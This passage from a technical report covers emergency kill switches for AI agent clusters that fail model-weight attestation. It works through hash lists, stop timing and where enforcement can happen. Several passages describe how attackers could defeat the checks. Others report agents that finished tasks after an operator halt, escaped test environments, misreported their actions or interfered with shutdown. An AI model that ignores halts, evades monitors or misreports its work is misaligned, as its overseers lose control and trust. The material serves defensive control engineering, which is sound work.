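Companies rarely replace a model on every server at once. They update a few servers, watch for problems and continue, so old and new versions run side by side for hours. Suppose the fifty-server company moves from version 7 to version 8 five servers at a time, and its approved list has room for only one hash. Some servers will then fail the check no matter when the company changes the list. If it changes the list before the update, all fifty fail. If it waits until the first five servers have moved, those five have already failed, and the other 45 fail once the list changes.

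The answer is to let the list hold both hashes for a while. RFC 9334 already counts membership in a set of reference values as a valid test. An update could then go like this:

1. The company publishes list 42, which approves versions 7 and 8 and gives version 7 an expiry time of six o'clock that evening.
2. Every verifier confirms that it has list 42.
3. The servers move to version 8, five at a time.
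4. At six o'clock version 7 expires, and any server still running it fails the check.

The company signs each list so that nobody else can add a hash. The list's number stops an attacker from bringing back an old list, provided that verifiers refuse any number lower than the last one they accepted. If version 8 turns out to be faulty, the company has to issue list 43 with version 7 approved again, because verifiers would reject list 41.

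During the overlap, which ends at six o'clock, an attacker can put version 7 back on an updated server without causing a mismatch. A stricter list could specify which version each server should be running at each stage, but it would have more entries that somebody might get wrong. Keeping the overlap short is easier, but a server that is offline during the update may then fail the check when it returns. Such a server should install the new version before its agents start.

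*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) addresses the same problem for ordinary software. It proposes a repository of packages that carry digital signatures for the files they change, so a monitoring system can recognise a legitimate update even if the file's hash is new. A publisher's signature could do the same for models. But it would also cover every other model from that publisher, so the company would still need its own list of versions it has approved for each task.

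Verifiers also have to stop using verdicts based on an old list. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a system that does this for scripts and other resources on web pages. When an administrator changes a policy, the system discards the stored decisions for that policy on the server and notifies clients to discard theirs. The study also discusses the choice administrators face when a resource changes unexpectedly. If they block it, a harmless change breaks the page until someone updates the policy, but if they allow it, a malicious script may get through.

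Before a new list takes effect, the company could run it against last week's attestation reports to see which healthy servers it would have stopped. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes keeping attestation records so that auditors can replay past events and run "what if" attestations. It also describes keeping approved policies in a signed history, so nobody can later deny what the rules were.

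Control of the list is also a risk, because anyone who can remove the current model's hash can shut down the whole cluster without touching a server. The company may want that power if it discovers a backdoor in the approved model, but it should require two people to sign such a change.

### Failing closed and failing open

The main argument for failing closed is that if the enforcement point fails open, an attacker who has swapped a model can defeat the check by blocking the reports from one server or knocking the verifier offline. RFC 9334 supports this argument, since its relying party does not believe that a machine is compliant until a genuine result satisfies its policy. Under that rule, agents without a current result have no permission to run.

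However, attacks cause very few verifier outages. A verifier that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and without a spare, a cluster that fails closed will be down for most of that time too. Stopping agents that people depend on, such as those that route emergency calls, may do more harm than letting them run with a small chance that a model has been swapped.

A rough comparison of costs makes the disagreement clearer. Let *q* be the probability that a missing report hides a real compromise, *H* the harm the agents would do if it does, and *C* the cost of stopping them. Failing closed is the cheaper policy when

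*q* × *H* > *C*

If stopping costs $10,000 and a compromised cluster could do $5 million of damage, failing closed is worthwhile whenever *q*, the probability that a missing report means the cluster is compromised, exceeds 0.2%. For most outages, *q* is probably well below that. But *q* depends on the policy. If attackers know that the cluster fails open, they have a reason to begin every attack by cutting off the verifier, which makes a missing report much stronger evidence of compromise.

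Failing closed attracts attackers who only want to stop the service. Nikou and colleagues point out that a refusal can keep a system safe and still deny people the service. When they flooded their test network with traffic, the average decision time rose from 423 to 539 milliseconds. The slowest decision took 656 milliseconds, just over the 654.5 milliseconds allowed in their tightest case. They ran only seven trials under load and did not attempt an actual attack.

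Someone with write access can provoke a false failure more directly by changing one byte of a weight file, and someone who has taken over a verifier can declare healthy machines unfit. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) considers compromised verifiers among the small computers that control a car's functions. It limits the damage by using a mild response, which is to reboot the accused computer at a "safe" time. Waiting for a safe time would be too slow for an agent about to make a payment.

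Requiring two of three verifiers to agree before renewing or cancelling a server's permission would protect the cluster from any single compromised verifier and reduce accidental outages. If each verifier is down 0.1% of the time and their failures are independent, two or more will be down together for about 90 seconds a year. The failures won't be independent if all three verifiers install the same faulty upgrade on the same night, so the company should upgrade them on different days.

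For agents that move money or change other systems, the better policy is to fail closed after a short grace period and to spend money on making such stops rare. Failing open is reasonable where a stop could hurt people. The company could also set different policies for different actions, such as blocking payments during an outage while letting agents continue to read and draft.

### One server or the whole cluster

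The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends largely on how many machines each alarm stops. If each of the 864 false alarms a day stops only the machine concerned for five minutes, the company loses 72 of its 240,000 daily machine-hours, or 0.03%. If each alarm stops all 10,000 machines for that long, the cluster hardly runs at all, because a new alarm occurs every 100 seconds on average.

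So a failed check should normally stop only the agents on the machine that failed it. Keylime can support this. In the cloud system described in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime responded to a violation on one server by revoking that server's network key, and the other servers cut their connections to it within about three seconds.

Several failures at once are evidence of a shared cause. With 10,000 machines and independent errors, three or more machines will fail in the same second about once every ten weeks, and five or more about once in 38,000 years. If five fail together, they almost certainly share a cause, which could be an attack that is spreading or an update that somebody forgot to register.

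The checks should stay on during a mass failure, because otherwise an attacker could disable the switch by compromising enough servers. Each server that reports an unapproved hash should still stop. The threshold should determine what happens to the servers that pass, and the verifier can quickly look for a harmless explanation. If all the failing servers report the same hash, and it belongs to a release scheduled for that hour, the approved list is probably out of date. If they report several unknown hashes, or no release was due, the case for stopping the passing servers is much stronger.

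A person can help with that wider decision, but only if the alarms are rare and easy to understand. An operator can't properly consider an alarm every 100 seconds, and after approving 300 harmless ones will probably approve the next without looking. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (Sturmann and Peters, 2025) lists clear results and ways to handle system updates among the things that practical attestation still needs.

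The first stop should not wait for a person to confirm it. Stopping twenty agents by mistake usually does little harm, while a compromised agent can send a payment before anyone has opened the alert. Human confirmation is more useful before the company restarts a stopped server, adds an unknown hash to the approved list, or shuts down servers that are still passing their checks. For that last decision, the company also needs a time limit and a default in case nobody answers. If the agents can do serious damage and the failures have no harmless explanation, the default should be to shut the servers down.

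## How fast the stop must be

Engineers who build safety systems for factories and cars work out how soon after a fault somebody could get hurt, then require the system to finish reacting before then. The termination target for an agent cluster can be set the same way, rather than by picking a round number such as five seconds.

### From the harm to the target

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, calls this period the process safety time. It runs from a failure that could cause a hazardous event to the deadline for completing the protective action (Analog Devices, *The Importance of Time*). Suppose a person walks towards an uncaged robot at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption in machine safety. If a sensor detects the person two metres from danger, the system has 1.25 seconds to stop the robot.

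ISO 26262, which adapts the standard for road vehicles, has a similar concept called the fault-tolerant time interval. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the rule:

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

In car safety, detection time runs from the fault to its discovery, and reaction time runs from discovery until the car is in a safe state. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies these terms to networks of connected devices. It defines the interval available for detection and reaction as the minimum time in which the fault could lead to a failure. The average time to harm would be too long a limit.

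A single system can have several such intervals. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), engineers identify the hazards and set at least one safety goal for each serious one. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) gives each safety goal its own time limit. A company could do the same for its agents. An altered model that pays invoices can do harm with its next call, while one that drafts replies may do no harm for an hour if a person reads every draft before it goes out.

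For payments, the company can calculate the target from the loss it is willing to bear:

target = acceptable loss ÷ loss per second

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent makes a call every two seconds, and one call in fifty is a payment averaging $2,000. Together the agents pay out $20,000 a second. If the company can bear a loss of $20,000, it has one second to stop them all. If the fault affects only one server, whose twenty agents pay out $400 a second, the company has 50 seconds. An attacker would probably make more and larger payments than usual, so the calculation should use the highest rate that the company's payment limits allow.

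Permissions can also be limited by number of calls instead of time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares the two. An agent making 100 calls a second can make 6,000 unauthorised calls before a 60-second permission expires, but at most 50 if the permission covers only 50 calls. Parakhin's simulation reproduces these figures exactly, as expected, because they follow from the arithmetic. However, an agent making one call every two seconds would take 100 seconds to use up its 50 calls. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so 1,000 agents could make 50,000 calls between them. A permission that ends after 50 calls or five seconds, whichever comes first, would limit both fast and slow agents.

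Some harms leave no time to react. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) describes an electrical device in which any wrongly supplied current is immediately dangerous, so the fault-tolerant time is zero seconds. The system has to prevent that current from flowing, because no system can detect the fault and stop it in time. Deleting a database that has no backup and publishing a secret are similar cases.

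Irreversible actions have to be checked before they happen. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a gate that checks each change an agent wants to make to cloud infrastructure. It added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes, which manages containers, and 137 milliseconds to a change in an Amazon firewall. The gate looked up withdrawn permissions in a local copy refreshed every five seconds, so after a withdrawal it took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start refusing requests. Reading the local copy took 0.03 milliseconds, and a lookup that didn't find its entry there took 2.4 milliseconds. A fresh lookup therefore seems fast enough to do before every irreversible action. An agent about to delete a database could also wait a second while its server hashes the model's weights again.

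### Adding up the delays

For everything else, the company needs to know how long a stop can take. Five delays add up:

worst-case time = checking interval + evidence and verification + confirmation + delivery + enforcement

The table gives a worked example for a five-second target, including how many calls 1,000 agents could make during each delay if they all kept working.

| Delay | Time | Basis | Calls |
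|---|---|---|---|
| Checking interval | 1.0 s | Configured | 500 |
| Evidence and verification | 0.5 s | Assumed | 250 |
| Confirmation | 1.0 s | Configured | 500 |
| Delivery | 2.3 s | Measured in another system | 1,150 |
| Enforcement | 0.2 s | Assumed | 100 |
| Total | 5.0 s | | 2,500 |

Weights swapped just after a check go undetected until the next check, a second later. Hashing a terabyte on GPUs takes about 0.2 seconds at best, which leaves 0.3 seconds to sign the result, send it and compare it with the approved list. Confirming a failure takes another second, because the next check must fail too. The delivery time comes from *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), in which the slowest 1% of commands to the busiest site in the agent system took 2.3 seconds or more. The last 0.2 seconds allow for killing processes or closing connections.

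The column showing the basis for each figure follows *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), which marks each delay as specified, configured or measured. In that paper's delay budget for a robot, the light curtain takes 11 milliseconds to detect a person and the safety controller takes 15 to 40 milliseconds to run its program. The whole response takes about 1.1 seconds, mostly because the robot is slow to stop moving. In the agent cluster, delivering the stop order takes longest.

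The five delays use up the whole target, so a small overrun in any of them would make the stop miss it. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) discusses a common rule of thumb that a safety system should respond in less than half the process safety time. By that rule, a five-second stop suits only harms that take more than ten seconds to occur.

Dearden finds the rule somewhat arbitrary and argues that the margin should depend on how much the equipment will slow down with age, as valves stick and sensors get dirty. Halving the time allows for a slowdown of about 7% a year over ten years, but he suggests allowing only 0.5% a year for electronics that are not expected to slow down. Servers don't wear the way valves do, but a kill switch can slow down much more suddenly than a valve. If the company installs a model twice the size, for example, hashing takes twice as long on the same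 GPUs. The company should time the switch again after each such change, even if the original margin was generous.

The easiest way for the company to gain some margin is to drop the confirmation and act on the first valid report of an unapproved hash, which lets it finish in four seconds. It could also combine some of the services involved. *Centralization potential* notes that moving a car function from many components into one central computer shortens the delay but creates a single point of failure. The same is true of combining a verifier, a policy service and a gateway that have to pass messages to one another.

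The length of a stop also depends on when timing starts. Dearden measures process safety time from when the safety system trips, because the time of the original fault may be unknown. The stop in the table takes only 3.5 seconds when measured from the first failed verdict. But altered agents can do harm from the moment of the swap, so the termination target has to include the time before the swap is detected. A figure in milliseconds, such as the one NVIDIA gives for Sentry, is comparable with such a target only if it is measured from the fault.

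### Detection time in AEGIS

AEGIS, the monitoring system for scientific computing clusters, provides measurements of the first two delays. It checks what agents do instead of hashing their models, but its verifier also uses signed reports that arrive at regular intervals.

Each agent has a profile that limits five things:

- **Data access:** which files it may read or change, and how much data.
- **Network:** which addresses it may contact, and how much it may send.
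- **Tools:** which programs it may launch.
- **Execution:** how long it may run, with how much memory, and on which machines.
- **Data flow:** whether it may pass data to other projects or agents.

A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model draft it from a task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number in Slurm, the cluster's job scheduler, to prevent an attacker from substituting a more permissive profile.

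AEGIS's probes record six kinds of system call, a program's requests to the operating system to open, read or write a file, connect to an address, send data, or launch another program. A collector on the machine signs the record and sends it to the central verifier, every second by default. The verifier also issues random challenges so that a machine cannot delay its reports.

The verifier combines the records of all the agents, so it can flag a possible hidden channel when one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards. When Li and colleagues switched this check off in a controlled test, AEGIS missed the attack in which several agents worked together to leak data.

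AEGIS grades each violation and responds through Slurm:

| Violation | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the agent's processor time and memory |
| Moderate | Revoke its access to shared files |
| Severe | Suspend its job |
| Critical | Terminate its job and revoke its credentials |

Only the responses to severe and critical violations would count as a kill switch. An agent can still send a payment if it is slowed, or if it loses its shared files but keeps its network connection.

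Li and colleagues measured how long detection took at different checking intervals:

| Checking interval | Median detection time | Longest wait for the next check | Verifier's processor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 0.44% |
| 1 s | 500 ms | 1 s | 0.039% |
| 10 s | 5 s | 10 s | 0.0039% |

The median is half the interval because every attack began midway between two reports. At the one-second interval, detection took 500.2 milliseconds, all but a fraction of a millisecond of it spent waiting for the next report. An attack just after a report would have gone unnoticed for nearly the whole interval, so a worst-case budget should use the third column.

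The evidence is limited in other ways. Li and colleagues ran three trials of each attack on one real machine. They tested larger numbers of agents only in a controlled study, where the overhead rose from 1.1% with ten agents to 4% with 500. More importantly, they measured time only up to detection and did not report how long Slurm took to suspend or terminate a job, so we cannot tell from their results how long delivery and enforcement take. They acknowledge that the time an attacker has also depends on the path from verdict to containment, and that very sensitive systems may need to block some actions directly.

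Frequent checks add little overhead for AEGIS because its reports are small, but frequently hashing a model can use much of the GPUs' time. If hashing a terabyte keeps the GPUs busy for 0.2 seconds, doing it every second takes 20% of their time, and doing it every ten seconds takes 2%. Doing it every 100 milliseconds is impossible.

*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) describes a controller for mobile phone networks that checks its applications for tampering every five seconds. The checks detected every alteration in the tests. According to the study, they don't have to meet the controller's own deadlines, which range from 10 milliseconds to one second. That may be fine for the network's performance, but an application that makes a decision every 10 milliseconds could make 500 decisions between being tampered with and the next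 check. Whether five seconds is short enough depends on what those decisions can do.

### The slowest deliveries

AEGIS had none of the network delays that dominate the five-second budget. Zhan and colleagues found in pilot runs that the slowest 1% of their system's commands took at least 187 to 329 milliseconds, depending on the site, so they planned for 400. In the main runs, when messages queued up, that figure reached up to 2,299 milliseconds at the busiest site, although the median time to confirmed containment was only 0.18 seconds. A company that budgeted from such a median would allow too little time for a step that can take more than two seconds.

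The slowest deliveries matter even more when many servers have to stop, because the cluster is not safe until the last one has obeyed. Suppose each order has a 1% chance of arriving late, independently of the others. With one server, the stop is late once in a hundred times. With fifty, the chance that at least one order is late is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

To have a 99% chance of stopping all fifty in time, the company can let no more than one order in 5,000 be late, assuming the delays are independent. In practice they won't be, since one congested network can hold up every order at once. Sending fifty orders and waiting for fifty confirmations may cause some of that congestion.

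Where the company runs the switch also affects these delays. *Tremulant* (2026) measured cloud platforms that run small programs on demand and found that all of them were occasionally very slow. On one platform, leaving out the slowest 1% of requests reduced the average time by as much as a third. On five of six platforms, more than half of the slowest 0.01% of requests went to programs that were already running, so the usual explanation, that the platform has to start a program before it can answer, doesn't account for most of those delays. On an ordinary rented server, even the slowest 0.5% of requests were only slightly slower than usual, which makes it a better place for a verifier.

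Even a well-chosen server doesn't guarantee a fast enough stop. *Process Safety Time*, a definition from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, specifies that a safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. According to Analog Devices, engineers of safety networks add up the longest guaranteed times and use measurements only to check that the total is plausible. The 5.0-second budget doesn't meet that standard, because one command in a hundred to the busiest site took longer than the 2.3 seconds allowed. To put a firm limit on this delay, the company would need a lease that expires on the server itself, which doesn't depend on a message arriving.

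### Three targets compared

The target determines which methods the company can use. The table compares three, again assuming 1,000 agents that each make a call every two seconds.

| | 100 milliseconds | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls before the stop | 50 | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| Hashing a terabyte again | Too slow | On GPUs | On GPUs or many CPU streams |
| Confirmation | None | One repeat, with no margin | Several repeats |
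| Central decision | Too slow | Possible if delivery is fast | Yes, with time to resend orders |
| Human review | No | No | A quick yes or no |

With a target of 100 milliseconds, the server has to detect the fault and stop the agents on its own. Even at the shortest interval that Li and colleagues tested, the full 100 milliseconds could pass before the verifier had any evidence. Some features of *AttestLLM* would help. It blocks a model when something writes to the model's memory, ends a check of sampled layers at the first mismatch, and aborts the model if a reply doesn't arrive within the expected time. But the component that makes the decision has to be separate from the software it may need to stop, so this target probably requires protected hardware on every server.

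The response also has to be ready in advance. *Agentic RDZ* (2026) describes a system that protects radio users from interference, and compares an automatic response with one managed by an AI agent. The automatic response applies a protective action the system has already worked out. Choosing it takes 0.14 milliseconds of computing, and the design allows 200 milliseconds from sensing to action. In ten trials, the AI agent took a median of about 74 seconds to detect the interference, decide what to do, act, and verify the result. A faster model would shorten this, but the agent in that system would have missed even a one-minute target.

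Five seconds is enough for a central verifier to hash the whole model and compare reports from several servers, but the verifier has to send its orders as soon as it decides. If the servers only ask for new orders every five seconds, as the broker did with its list of withdrawn permissions, the wait between requests alone can use up the five-second target.

If the stop can take a minute, a company doesn't need GPUs for hashing. Suppose it checks every 20 seconds, and 64 CPU streams take 10 seconds to hash a terabyte. Repeating the check once adds 20 seconds, and delivery and enforcement add 2.5, for a total of 52.5 seconds. If the company skips the repeat, a person has 27.5 seconds to decide. That is enough time to answer a prepared question such as "Did you release a new model this hour?" but not to investigate.

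While that person is thinking, 1,000 agents make almost 14,000 calls, which is another reason to pause the agents before asking. The one-minute option makes more sense where even a brief pause would be harmful.

### What speed costs in false stops

More frequent checks cause more false alarms. If one check in a million fails when nothing is wrong, fifty servers checked every 100 milliseconds will produce about 43 false alarms a day. Checking every second reduces this to about four a day, and checking every minute to about one every two weeks. A short target time for the stop also leaves less time to repeat a failed check, so more false alarms lead to stops.

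Tight deadlines for reports are a bigger problem. Suppose the company treats a server as failed whenever its report takes longer than 99% of reports normally do. With fifty servers reporting once a second, it will wrongly stop one every two seconds. The deadline therefore has to allow for unusually slow reports or several missed ones, and this wait has to fit within the target.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) sets a different waiting time for each kind of fault. The system detects a frozen AI processor in about 2 milliseconds. It waits 50 milliseconds before treating a missing heartbeat signal as a failure, and 2 seconds before treating a sensor as faulty. The longer waits are meant to keep brief disturbances from triggering a response.

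There is little evidence about how often a fast switch would stop healthy agents. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, but these included only 42 actions. Even if those actions were a fair sample, the true rate could be as high as 7% per action, which would be far too high for agents that make 500 calls a second.

Spare machines make each false stop less disruptive. In the robot system, a second computer takes over while the first restarts, which takes about 40 seconds. A company with a few spare servers running the approved model could do much the same for new work, so it could tolerate stopping a suspect server on the first mismatch.

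## Where to cut off an agent's ability to act

The five-second budget leaves 0.2 seconds for enforcement. That is enough to kill a process on one machine, but by then the agent may have started other programs, and a login token it obtained an hour ago may still work. How much a stop achieves depends on where it takes effect (the enforcement point), and most clusters will need several enforcement points.

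### Asking the agent to stop

The simplest method is to send the agent a message telling it to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested this on agents doing a routine health check of a server, a task that takes several commands. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice that its operator had halted the operation. The notice came at the end of the command's output in half of the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

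GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the output, and when it was in the conversation they acknowledged it every time but still finished the health check. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested only with the notice in the output, stopped in 16 of 20 trials. A similar notice worked more often at login, before the agent had begun its task. Across four models, agents turned back in 66 of 80 of those trials.

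These models are old (GPT-4o came out in 2024), and newer ones may comply more often. But a kill switch for failed attestation can't depend on the model complying, because compliance varied widely between models and the operator doesn't know which model is running when a hash doesn't match.

Munirathinam then moved the stop into the harness, the ordinary program that passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results. An interceptor scanned each result and ended the agent's loop when it found the halt notice. It stopped the agent in all 120 trials with six models, and never triggered in 60 trials without a halt. Without the interceptor, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 trials and took 195 further actions in total. The interceptor's perfect score is by design, because the model never gets another turn once the notice arrives.

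As built, the interceptor would make a poor kill switch. It acts on commands in tool output, so anyone who can write to a page that an agent reads could stop the agent. It also has to wait for a tool to return a result, which may take an hour if the agent has started a long job. An attestation-triggered switch should accept signed commands directly from the service that makes the decision and be able to interrupt a running tool.

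### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands on its own server can start programs outside the harness. With enough privileges, it can also edit or kill the harness. NVIDIA (2026) cites recent reports from several AI laboratories of agents that broke out of their test environments, some of which misreported what they had done. Researchers have also seen models interfere with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

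The program that enforces the stop should run under an account the agent can't use, or on another machine. The agent's credentials shouldn't let it change the stopping policy or the list of approved hashes. Every route from the agent to the outside world needs an enforcement point, since blocking one route achieves little if the agent can take another. The agent also shouldn't be able to set the clock that determines when its permission expires.

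If attestation fails because an attacker swapped the weights, the attacker may also control the server's operating system, and could ignore an order to kill the agents while reporting that they have stopped. At least one enforcement point therefore has to be off the suspect machine, or on hardware that the machine's operating system can't control.

### From the process to the power supply

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort kill switches by intervention level. The levels range from the software and communications that let an AI system act to the hardware and buildings it runs on. At each level, someone is technically able to carry out a shutdown, though not necessarily the system's developer or owner. Each level allows narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data-centre operator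 can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

The table applies this approach to an agent cluster, starting with the software closest to the agent. The speeds are rough estimates of how long it takes to carry out an order once it arrives, except for the network card's figure, which comes from NVIDIA.

| Enforcement point | What stops | What may survive | Speed | What else it disrupts | Who controls it |
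|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent process | The agent's loop | Programs it launched | Milliseconds | Little | The company |
| Container or virtual machine | Everything inside | Jobs on other machines | Under a second if forced | Other agents inside | The company or its cloud provider |
| Scheduler | Restarts, new jobs, running jobs | Agents on unreachable servers | Seconds | Other work in the same job | The team running the cluster |
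| Model gateway | New replies from the model | Running programs, local models | Milliseconds | Other users, if the block is broad | The company or the model's provider |
| Tool gateway | Calls that pass through it | Direct connections | Milliseconds | Other users of a blocked tool | The company or the tool's owner |
| Credential service | New logins and renewals | Unexpired tokens | Seconds to hours | Anything sharing the account | The company or an identity provider |
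| Network card | Traffic through the card | Local computing, other links | Milliseconds | Everything using the blocked connection | The infrastructure operator |
| Power supply | Everything on the server | Work handed to other machines | Seconds | Every job on the server | The data-centre operator |

The operating system can kill a process quickly, even if the process doesn't respond. However, the agent's other programs may continue, as in the attack on Enclawed in which fifteen simulation processes kept running after their supervisors had stopped. A payment request that has already left the server may also still go through. Cluster software often restarts a process that dies, so the company should block restarts before it kills anything. Otherwise, a new agent could be running on the same altered weights a second later.

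Stopping the whole container also stops the programs that the agent started inside it. But by default, Kubernetes gives a container up to 30 seconds to shut down before forcing it, which is six times the target for the whole termination, so an operator needs a much shorter wait for emergency stops. An operator can instead pause a virtual machine and keep the contents of its memory for investigators. The paused agent keeps its credentials, though, and would continue where it left off if somebody resumed the machine.

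The scheduler controls which jobs run on which servers, so it is the natural place to block restarts and stop many agents at once. But it relies on a program on each server to carry out its commands. If the network connection to a server fails, the agents there can keep running even after an operator has deleted their jobs from the scheduler's records.

Checking agents' requests to the scheduler has gaps too. Munirathinam built a check for Kubernetes that can refuse an agent's request to create, change or delete something, but it doesn't receive requests that only read data. If the check breaks, it lets requests through to avoid locking up the cluster, so a kill switch with that setting would fail open.

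Closing the model gateway prevents an agent from choosing its next step and is easy to reverse, because the agent's files and memory stay intact. But the harness may still carry out instructions from the model's last reply. If the weights are on the same server as the agents, the agents' requests may never pass through an outside gateway. If the model runs on separate servers, the gateway can stop using the server with the unapproved hash and send requests to a healthy one. The agents would then continue with an approved model, although they might still act on what the altered model told them.

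A tool gateway blocks actions closer to the point where they would cause harm. It can refuse payments while still allowing searches, and it works wherever the model runs. But it covers only the tools connected through it. An agent with a command line and an open internet connection may be able to reach a payment service directly, so the company has to block that route or keep the agent from getting the payment credentials.

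Revoking an agent's credentials can stop it after it has moved to another machine, when killing its original process no longer can. How soon the agent loses access depends on how the receiving systems check credentials. If they accept a one-hour token without checking whether it has been revoked, revoking it ten minutes after issue leaves the agent 50 more minutes of access. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay, as does checking for revocation on every request. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports NVIDIA's statement that a product from the software company ServiceNow can revoke an agent's access within seconds. Each agent also needs its own account, because revoking a shared one cuts off every agent that uses it.

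Cutting a server's power works even if an attacker controls the operating system, because servers usually have a separate management chip that can switch them off. NVIDIA (2026) says one rack of its Vera processors can run more than 11,000 agent environments, so switching off a rack because of one bad server could stop thousands of healthy agents. A power cut also erases memory that investigators might want to examine, and can damage files that programs are writing. If the server is set to restart when power returns, the agents may restart too.

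When one server fails attestation, a sensible sequence would be to block its agents at the tool gateway, revoke their credentials and stop sending the server new work, none of which requires its cooperation. The company could then kill the processes and, if they didn't stop, cut the server's power. Feldgoise and colleagues also suggest matching the intervention to the incident. Restricting access to the model may be enough against a malicious customer, but stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may take several broader interventions and more coordination.

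### NVIDIA's OpenShell and Sentry

NVIDIA's system combines a software sandbox with enforcement on separate hardware. The software, OpenShell, treats the agent as untrusted the whole time it runs. NVIDIA describes four parts:

- **Gateway:** starts, manages and ends the sandboxes and distributes their policies.
- **Supervisor:** checks the agent's outgoing requests and controls its access to credentials, from outside the sandbox.
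- **Sandbox:** isolates the agent and limits the files and processes it can reach.
- **Policy prover:** uses formal methods to check that a policy grants no more than the organisation's maximum permissions.

The gateway could stop an agent by ending its sandbox, and the supervisor could do so by refusing its requests. If the supervisor adds credentials to each request and never gives them to the agent, withdrawing them takes effect on the next request, and the agent has no token left to use. A company could use the policy prover to check an emergency policy in advance, though the prover doesn't stop agents itself.

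The sandbox relies on two features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Landlock restricts which files a process can open, and seccomp blocks dangerous system calls. NVIDIA says the Landlock rules still apply if an agent escapes its container. However, the rules limit a running agent but don't stop it, and an attacker who controls the kernel could get around them.

NVIDIA's Sentry software runs on a BlueField-4 card, a network card that has its own processor and is isolated from the server's operating system. NVIDIA places the card on the server's only path to the model. Sentry decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against a policy, so it can cut the agent off from the model even if an attacker controls the server. NVIDIA also describes software for the card that blocks connections between machines and checks each request to open, read or write a file on networked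 storage.

A block on the card may not isolate the whole server. The technology services company WWT says a server tray in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system has one BlueField-4 and four other network adapters. Some clusters link their servers through InfiniBand, a fast network separate from Ethernet, and WWT mentions monitoring that traffic but not blocking it. An operator would have to check that agents can't use those links to send work to another server. Programs on the server can also keep running after the card blocks their traffic.

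### What Sentry can measure

Sentry can base its policies on what is running as well as on what an agent requests. A summary from NVIDIA lists container hashes, the integrity of processes and approved software lists among the inputs. The measurements come from a component called Argus, which runs on the card and reads the server's memory directly. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it can report:

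- a hash of the image from which each container started;
- SHA-256 hashes of the programs and libraries in use, for comparison with an approved list;
- the location and command-line arguments of each program;
- possible changes to a file that a program had open for writing, with a hash of the file.

Argus raises a high-severity alert if a container runs a program that wasn't in its original image or differs from the version there. This would catch an attacker who replaced the agent's harness with another compiled program. It might miss a change to a harness written as a script, because the program that runs the script would stay the same.

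None of the listed measurements is a hash of the weights in GPU memory. If the company packs the weights into the container image, the image's hash covers them, but only as they were in the image. The alert for changed files might also catch someone overwriting a weight file. Neither would detect changes made to the weights after they were loaded onto the GPU. To use Sentry for the odd server, the company would have to connect the result of its own weight check to Sentry's policy.

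A sample program in NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide* checks a process after it has started. The card hashes the parts of the process's memory that should never change, such as its program code, and compares the results with hashes taken when the server was presumed safe. The example command waits three seconds between scans, so the wait before detection could use up more than half of a five-second target. The program reports a pass or fail after each scan and exits at the first failure, but it leaves the monitored process running. To stop the process automatically, an operator has to connect the program's report to an enforcement point.

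NVIDIA claims that Sentry contains threats in milliseconds but does not appear to have published a measurement to support this. Blocking traffic on the card could plausibly take a few milliseconds after Sentry's decision. But when a changed program triggers the stop, the total time also includes the wait for Argus's next scan, and operators can set the delay between scans.

NVIDIA also says its security software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than some software-only approaches, but it doesn't give either detection time. A 1,000-fold speedup would reduce ten seconds to ten milliseconds, or an hour to 3.6 seconds.

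### Sending a stop order or letting a lease expire

A company can withdraw permission at any enforcement point by sending it a stop order or by not renewing the agents' leases. A stop order is usually faster, as Airlock's median of 0.18 seconds suggests, but if it gets lost, the agent keeps running. The company can't tell whether the order was lost or the server crashed, because either way no confirmation comes back.

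Repeating the order deals with random losses. If 1% of orders get lost independently, about 100 of 10,000 agents miss the first order and one misses the second as well. Repetition doesn't help if a server has lost its connection or an attacker is blocking the orders.

A lease still ends in those cases. If each renewal requires a passed check, the agent's permission ends within

lease duration + clock error

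of the last renewal. The size of the clock error depends on how the enforcement point measures the lease. If the lease ends at a stated time, an enforcement point whose clock is half a second slow will let the agent run for half a second too long. A safer method is to start a timer when the enforcement point sends its renewal request. The two clocks then don't have to show the same time, and a timer that runs 0.01% slow adds only half a millisecond to a five-second lease. Starting the timer when the reply arrives would be unsafe, because an attacker could hold back a good reply and use it later.

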